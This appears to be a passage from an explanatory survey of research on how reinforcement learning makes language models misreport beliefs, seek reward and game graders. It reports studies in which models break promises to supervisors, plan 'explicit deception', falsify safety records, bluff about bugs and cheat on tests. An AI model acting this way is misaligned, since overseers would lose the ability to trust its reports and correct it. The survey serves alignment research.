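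To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about whether the product had the feature, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated

bullshit index = 1 − size of the correlation between believed probability and claim.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

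The belief question is weaker evidence than it seems. The model could still see the product list, so a correct answer may show only that it could read the list when asked, not that it used this information while talking to the customer. The question also did not let the model answer "not specified", and training could have distorted the answer, since it too is a statement by the model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

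Lying can also register as indifference on the index. Suppose half the products have a feature and the assistant knows which ones. If it tells the truth about those and falsely claims the feature for 70% of the rest, the index is 0.58, even though every false claim contradicts what the assistant knows and favors a sale.

After training, the statements that most harmed buyers' decisions were literally true but left out something important, so checking each sentence against the model's beliefs would not catch them.

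### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another approach is to change a model's beliefs and see whether its behavior changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study reward-seeking, or choosing actions because one expects the grader to reward them. A model can earn high reward without reward-seeking. In the coin example, it might habitually reverse night flips without representing the grader.

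The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. Some documents described what the automatic grader rewarded, and others described what another authority wanted. None showed an AI acting on this information, so the model could not copy an example. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognized that it was being tested.

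Suppose the documents say only that the grader likes single quotation marks in code. A model that starts using them might be trying to please the grader, or might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The measure is

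grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when users want them.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3, all from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint.

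On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than the early ones did. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The evidence for this trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

#### Promises that depend on the grader

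The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
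|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Before training on any documents, it had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety records, showed the same pattern.

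In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint planned to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and its written reasoning included the phrase "explicit deception" for this plan. In that case at least, the false statement did not come from a mistaken belief about what the model would do.

#### How far the result goes

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of the four tests the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

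Højmark and colleagues' evidence that reward-seeking rises during reinforcement learning comes from a single run, so they do not conclude that reinforcement learning always increases it. Most of their tests were short programming tasks. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in particular situations, not a fixed trait, and they can't tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

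The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. If a model's behavior doesn't change, the model may have failed to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing or recalling them, and found that this did not adequately explain the trend.

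The study supports one part of the fallible-grader argument, that training can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks the grader will accept. It does not test whether the model's other beliefs are accurate. Højmark and colleagues expect this dependence to grow with further training, partly because pleasing the grader is useful in many kinds of tasks.

### Why a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide

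Models often write out their reasoning before acting, and this reasoning may show what they believe about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post from OpenAI, studied this reasoning in the same o3 run. On alignment tests, the share of responses stating that the model might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. But the model was sometimes wrong about what a test rewarded, so a model can reason about a grader without knowing the grader's errors.

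In the records test, the share of responses that reasoned about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3. Misaligned actions, such as falsifying the records, fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped mentioning the grader.

Internal measurements suggest that some thoughts about graders go unmentioned. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

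### Reading the truth inside a model that bluffs

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* points out that most analyses of this training grade a model's outputs and don't show what changes inside it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) are an exception. In *Honesty Is a Race*, they trained models with a grader that has a known blind spot and then examined the models' internal activity.

Suppose a model must say whether a program contains a bug. If it says "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and the grader can run the program to check. If it says "correct", tests can't prove the claim, so the grader pays it a fixed amount b without checking. Calling a buggy program correct is then a bluff that always pays. An attempt to expose the bug pays r, but only if the input works. If that happens with probability p, bluffing pays better whenever

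b > p × r.

If a model's attempts succeed 77% of the time and each success receives a reward of 1, bluffing yields more reward on average than attempting the task once the reward for bluffing exceeds 0.77.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule mainly on logic puzzles, in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The model received a fixed reward for saying that it did, even without a valid proof. To earn r for saying that it didn't, the model had to correctly list everything that did follow. They also tested two programming models and a model that could decline to answer mathematics questions. When honest attempts initially earned more than the guaranteed reward, training never ended with the model almost always choosing the guaranteed reward.

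When bluffs earned slightly more reward than attempts, the outcome depended on whether the model's attempts improved in time. In four runs where attempts initially earned 95% as much as bluffs, honesty fell sharply and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because practice raised the success rate from 77% to about 86%. In four comparison runs, the grader rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra and honesty collapsed in all four.

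Rewarding models too heavily for finding bugs caused the opposite error. When attempts initially received three times the reward of bluffs, the two programming models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after training, down from 80% and 74% before.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. Given one random puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked the pair correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The difference between the two kinds was therefore still present in the models' internal activity, even though the models no longer reliably stated it.

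The activity had changed, however. With its original cutoff, the probe now misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusions did not follow. This may be because the probe partly detects what the model is about to say. Before training, this model answered almost all of these puzzles honestly, so its planned answers nearly always matched the truth, and the probe had little opportunity to learn to tell the two apart.

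*Why2Speak* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with probes. It studies models that must decide whether to intervene and then explain what kind of intervention is needed. Reinforcement learning raised agreement between the models' stated reasons and the correct ones from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. Internal activity matched the stated reason better than the correct one at the end of the reasoning, but this match was largely absent before the reasoning began. A probe applied after a model explains itself may therefore recover the explanation instead of an earlier belief that led to it.

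### Distorted speech or altered knowledge?

This evidence could mean that reward training changes only what a model says and leaves its knowledge intact, or that repeated distortion eventually changes the knowledge too. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models mostly support the first interpretation, since the difference between the two kinds of puzzle was still easy to recover. But their training runs lasted at most a few hundred steps, and the shift in the probe's scores shows that training also changed the models' internal activity.

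Results from other kinds of training suggest that a model's statements can change with or without a large change in its beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes to examine what models represented as true while playing characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle's view that the Sun orbits the Earth. Instructions, examples in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented as true. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely, changed those representations substantially. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it shows that training can alter what a model represents as true, but not that reward usually does.

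The coin example suggests when each outcome is more likely. A model that forgets how the coin landed loses points if the sensor keeps rewarding it for knowing. If only the grader gives rewards, a model that believes the log scores just as well as one that knows where the log is wrong, so the reward does not preserve knowledge of the truth. That knowledge might still survive for a long time, especially with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. But because heuristics share parameters, updates that change the model's reports could also gradually erase it.

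Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles resemble the case with a sensor. A valid proof earned more than an unproved claim, so even the bluffing models were rewarded for working out what followed from the facts. Without that extra reward, they might not have remained accurate reasoners. A direct test would train two models to make the same false claims, give only one of them other tasks that require the truth, and compare their internal activity after long training. If the argument from reward is right, the model with the extra tasks would retain the truth better but misreport it no less often.

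## Why do unrewarded beliefs and habits spread during training?

A grader may reward only one property of a response, but training makes the whole response more likely, including any false belief or odd habit in it. The same effect occurs in animal breeding. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate what they call trait hitchhiking in language models, which they measure with an equation from evolutionary biology.

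### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. In a language model, the population is all the responses the model might give. Each response has a trait score, such as 1 if it contains a certain claim and 0 if it doesn't. A response's reinforcement is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

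The new average of the trait is the sum of every response's new probability times its new score. Since the new probability is the old one times the reinforcement, this equals the average of (reinforcement × new score) over the old responses. If we split the new score into the old score plus any change, and subtract the old average, we get

change in average trait = covariance of reinforcement and trait + average of (reinforcement × change in trait).

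The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so reinforcement always averages 1, which makes the first term a covariance. The derivation assumes that training gives no probability to responses that had none.

Suppose a model answers questions about coins, and some of its responses mention the false belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. The grader scores only the final answer, and one training step makes every right answer 10% more likely and every wrong answer 10% less likely.

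| Response | Share before | Reinforcement | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with the false belief | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Right answer, without it | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Wrong answer, with the false belief | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Wrong answer, without it | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

The false belief rises from 40% of responses to 42%, and the covariance is 0.02. The belief need not have helped with any answer, since the model might have picked it up from the same textbook that taught it careful arithmetic. If the belief were equally common among right and wrong answers, the covariance would be zero and the belief would not spread.

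The second term is zero for any trait we can read from the text, because a sentence that contains a false claim still contains it after the model changes. The term can be nonzero for beliefs inside the model, because the belief behind a given response can change. For example, the response "heads" might come from an internal estimate of 60% before a training step and 65% after it. If the estimate behind every response rises by 5 points, the average estimate rises by 5 points, even if no response becomes more or less likely.

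*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the Price equation as accounting, not as a law of how things change. The equation holds for any training step, whatever caused it, and we can calculate the covariance only after the model is updated. Soubki and colleagues agree that forecasting a whole training run would take further assumptions. Their tests of the equation therefore check whether a limited sample of responses can track a trait accurately, not whether the algebra is right.

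### Learning to trust a hint

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model. The model had to solve simple arithmetic problems, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by choosing from four possible answers. Each problem came with a hint saying that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints were correct and trained three copies of the model for each rate, plus three without hints. Each run used 1,600 questions and eight responses per question.

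To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers asked it 512 test questions twice, each time with a different false hint. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint recommended it and when the hint recommended another wrong answer. A model that ignores hints would choose it equally often in both cases.

| Hints correct during training | Runs that ended up following almost every false hint |
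|---|---|
| 90% | 2 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| No hints | 0 of 3 |

The Price equation closely estimated the total change in reliance on the hint. For each hint rate, its average estimate over the three runs was within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means complete reliance.

The contrast between 25% and 50% makes sense because a random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so hints that are right 25% of the time carry no information. Hints that are right only 10% of the time are evidence against the answer they give. Following hints that are right more often than chance is an easy way to earn reward, at least until the model becomes good at arithmetic.

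Copies trained with equally good hints still ended up differently, probably because copying the hint and doing the arithmetic compete for practice. A run that happens to improve its arithmetic early soon gets more reward by calculating, while one that copies hints early practices arithmetic less and may never get good enough at it to earn that higher reward. With only three runs per rate, the experiment can't show exactly how the odds of each outcome depend on the quality of the hints.

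#### Was it wrong to trust the hint?

A model trained with hints that are right 75% of the time could correctly believe that a hint has a 75% chance of being right. Whether it should follow a hint that disagrees with its own calculation depends on how good its arithmetic is. If its calculations are right 60% of the time, it should follow the hint, because when the two disagree, the hint is right in about 58% of cases and the calculation in about 29%, assuming that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers. If its calculations are right 99% of the time, the calculation is 33 times as likely to be right as the hint when they disagree.

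The copies trained without hints reached 99% on questions without hints, so the same model could learn the arithmetic. For a model with poor arithmetic, trusting the hint was a reasonable inference from its training examples, but the habit probably also kept its arithmetic poor.

The model's 75% estimate was accurate for the training questions but badly wrong for the test questions, where every hint was false. No single question revealed this change. The model also followed almost every hint, which was more than its estimate justified, since a quarter of these hints were wrong even in training.

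### Internal features

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits inside a 2-billion-parameter model while training it on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Before training, they picked the five features most strongly correlated with correct answers, the five most strongly correlated with wrong ones, and five with almost no correlation with either.

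Over 20 training steps, features of the first kind generally became more active and those of the second kind less active, while the unconnected ones mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The changes the equation predicted at each step correlated with the measured changes at 0.98.

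To get this result, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured. The same text therefore always produced the same feature activity, so the second term of the equation was zero. In ordinary training, a feature's meaning may shift as the model changes, and a tool that worked at the start may no longer measure the same thing. Auditors tracking a belief through a long training run would have to keep checking their tools.

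A developer who finds an unwanted trait spreading could subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. In the coin example, responses that mention the false belief would then spread only if they earned more reward than other responses. The penalty works only for traits the developer has thought to look for and can measure.

### Does reward become the goal?

The same reasoning applies to whatever drives a model's choices. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposed the behavioral selection model, in which a heuristic gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. We can predict whether a heuristic will spread by working out which actions it would produce during training and whether they would increase its later influence.

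Very different motivations can lead an AI to earn high reward in training. It might want reward for its own sake. It might want something in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and earn reward now so that developers deploy it with that goal intact. Or it might have no such goal and instead combine many narrow habits, like passing tests when it writes code and flattering users when it talks to them. With enough skill, each of these AIs would earn the maximum reward, so reward can't be used to distinguish them, even though they could behave very differently once nobody is grading them.

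Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward has no special advantage over wanting something closely tied to it, such as being the kind of model that training strengthens. It also says that such motivations are far from certain to arise.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that we should not assume a model trained on reward will want reward. Reward determines which of the model's computations the training program strengthens, but the model may never represent reward. A robot rewarded for picking up trash might acquire a habit like "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it". It would come to want reward only if it first thought about reward and those thoughts led to actions that training then strengthened.

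Turner's robot fits within Mallen's model as an AI with narrow habits. It is unclear when narrow habits are enough. They do well in situations the AI has practiced but give no guidance on a new kind of task. A heuristic of working out what the grader wants can earn reward on a new task immediately, so training strengthens it. Mallen thinks narrow habits could still suffice if developers use only a handful of reward functions, because the AI would need only one habit for each.

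Selection can also give a well-meaning model a false belief. Suppose a coding model wants to do what its developers intend, but one of the tests that grade its code is wrong. The model loses reward if it refuses to write code just to pass that test. Training might make the model care more about passing tests, or it might leave the model's goals unchanged and lead it to believe that the developers want such code. Both changes earn the same reward, and they would lead to different behavior only if the developers later convinced the model that they don't want such code.

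### Why varied training may favor general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures behind a trait's spread. The Price equation gives the total effect of selection on a trait, while this framework is meant to identify what produces that effect. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. One possible pressure is variety in training. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that more variety makes reward-seeking, which can help in any graded environment, more likely to emerge.

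A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a narrow habit succeeds n/(n + 10) of the time after n rounds of practice on its task. Suppose also that a general strategy is harder to learn and succeeds n/(n + 100) of the time, but practice on any task counts toward its n. After 1,000 rounds on a single task, the narrow habit succeeds 99% of the time and the general strategy 91%. If the 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each narrow habit gets only 10 rounds and succeeds half the time, while the general strategy still succeeds 91% of the time.

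*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a mathematical toy model. In each environment, the model being trained either reasons about reward or relies on local habits. Both approaches improve with practice, and improvements in one environment partly carry over to others. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the feedback involved, in which a highly rewarded behavior becomes more skillful and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of other motivations.

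With a single environment, reward-seeking can beat local habits if it earns more reward from the start and local habits don't catch up too fast, or if it starts with no advantage but improves much more quickly. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it earns more on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local habits do.

The toy model's main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor.

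The extra factor in policy gradient, which slows the growth of rare heuristics, can produce such a line. Let reward-seeking earn 0.2 more per response than local habits at first, with this advantage shrinking by 1% per update as the habits improve. Each update has a step size of 1, covers every environment, and carries over fully from each environment to all the others. Reward-seeking then takes over only if its starting share is above the following levels:

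| Number of environments | Smallest starting share that leads to takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.025% |

If reward-seeking starts with a smaller share, the local habits catch up before it is common enough to grow quickly. Having ten times as many environments offsets a starting share about ten times smaller.

*Physics of RL* calls its own assumptions unrealistic. For example, it sorts every response as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that skill gained without reward-seeking doesn't help a reward-seeker. One reader objected that thinking about the grader may not replace skill at the task. If a reward-seeker needs the same local skills as a non-reward-seeker, the extra reasoning is only a disadvantage. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

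The second reply matters for accuracy because variety in training should favor anything useful in many situations, including correct beliefs about how the world works and about graders. A model can acquire both kinds of belief, and which spreads more depends on how much each adds to reward.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Reward-seeking rose during the training of o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Comparing these two models doesn't show whether the variety of training environments caused the difference. A better test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments while keeping the total amount of training the same.

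### What the model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces, so a heuristic that never appears in one can't gain from its own success, however accurate it is. Each run in the hint experiment produced 12,800 responses. If a heuristic had a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given response, it would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in a run.

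Chance in sampling also matters for heuristics that do appear. Suppose two heuristics always earn full reward and each produces 10% of a model's responses, while the other 80% fail. In about 53% of groups of eight responses, exactly one of the two heuristics appears, and the update strengthens only that one. It then appears more often in later groups and tends to pull further ahead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows such runs starting from the same point and ending with very different mixtures. Larger groups and smaller update steps reduce the effect of luck.

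This loss of diversity doesn't reduce reward during training, but it can matter later. If every hint in the arithmetic experiment had been correct, copying the hint would have received as much reward as perfect arithmetic. Since policy gradient favors whichever of two equally rewarded heuristics is already more common, a run could have settled on copying and looked just as successful as one that settled on arithmetic. Geodesic finds the same effect in simulations of motives, where a well-meaning pattern of thought and a harmful one lead to the same behavior in training.

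A head start for a lower-reward heuristic delays a higher-reward one but doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading. Geodesic considers a model that can attempt its tasks honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly. But cheating still earns 0.2 more on average, so it keeps growing. With a step size of 1, and once nearly all the other responses are honest, cheating takes about 270 updates to grow from 1% of responses to half, and about 2,500 to grow from 0.1% to half. A developer who stops after 1,000 updates would see a cheating model in the first case and an honest one in the second.

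These figures describe average updates. A real run could go faster if the model happens to cheat early, or slower if it goes a long time without cheating. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way. Mallen raises the related possibility that a model caught and penalized for a crude cheat early in training never tries a subtler version that would have worked. In that case, the order of events would explain the result better than a comparison of rewards.

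Developers have some control over what a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that they should use it, because exploration determines which behaviors and motivations can be rewarded or penalized. For example, developers could train the model on examples of an accurate but rare heuristic before reinforcement learning begins. If this raised the heuristic's share from one response in 100,000 to one in 1,000, it would appear about 13 times in a run of 12,800 responses, even before reward had strengthened it.
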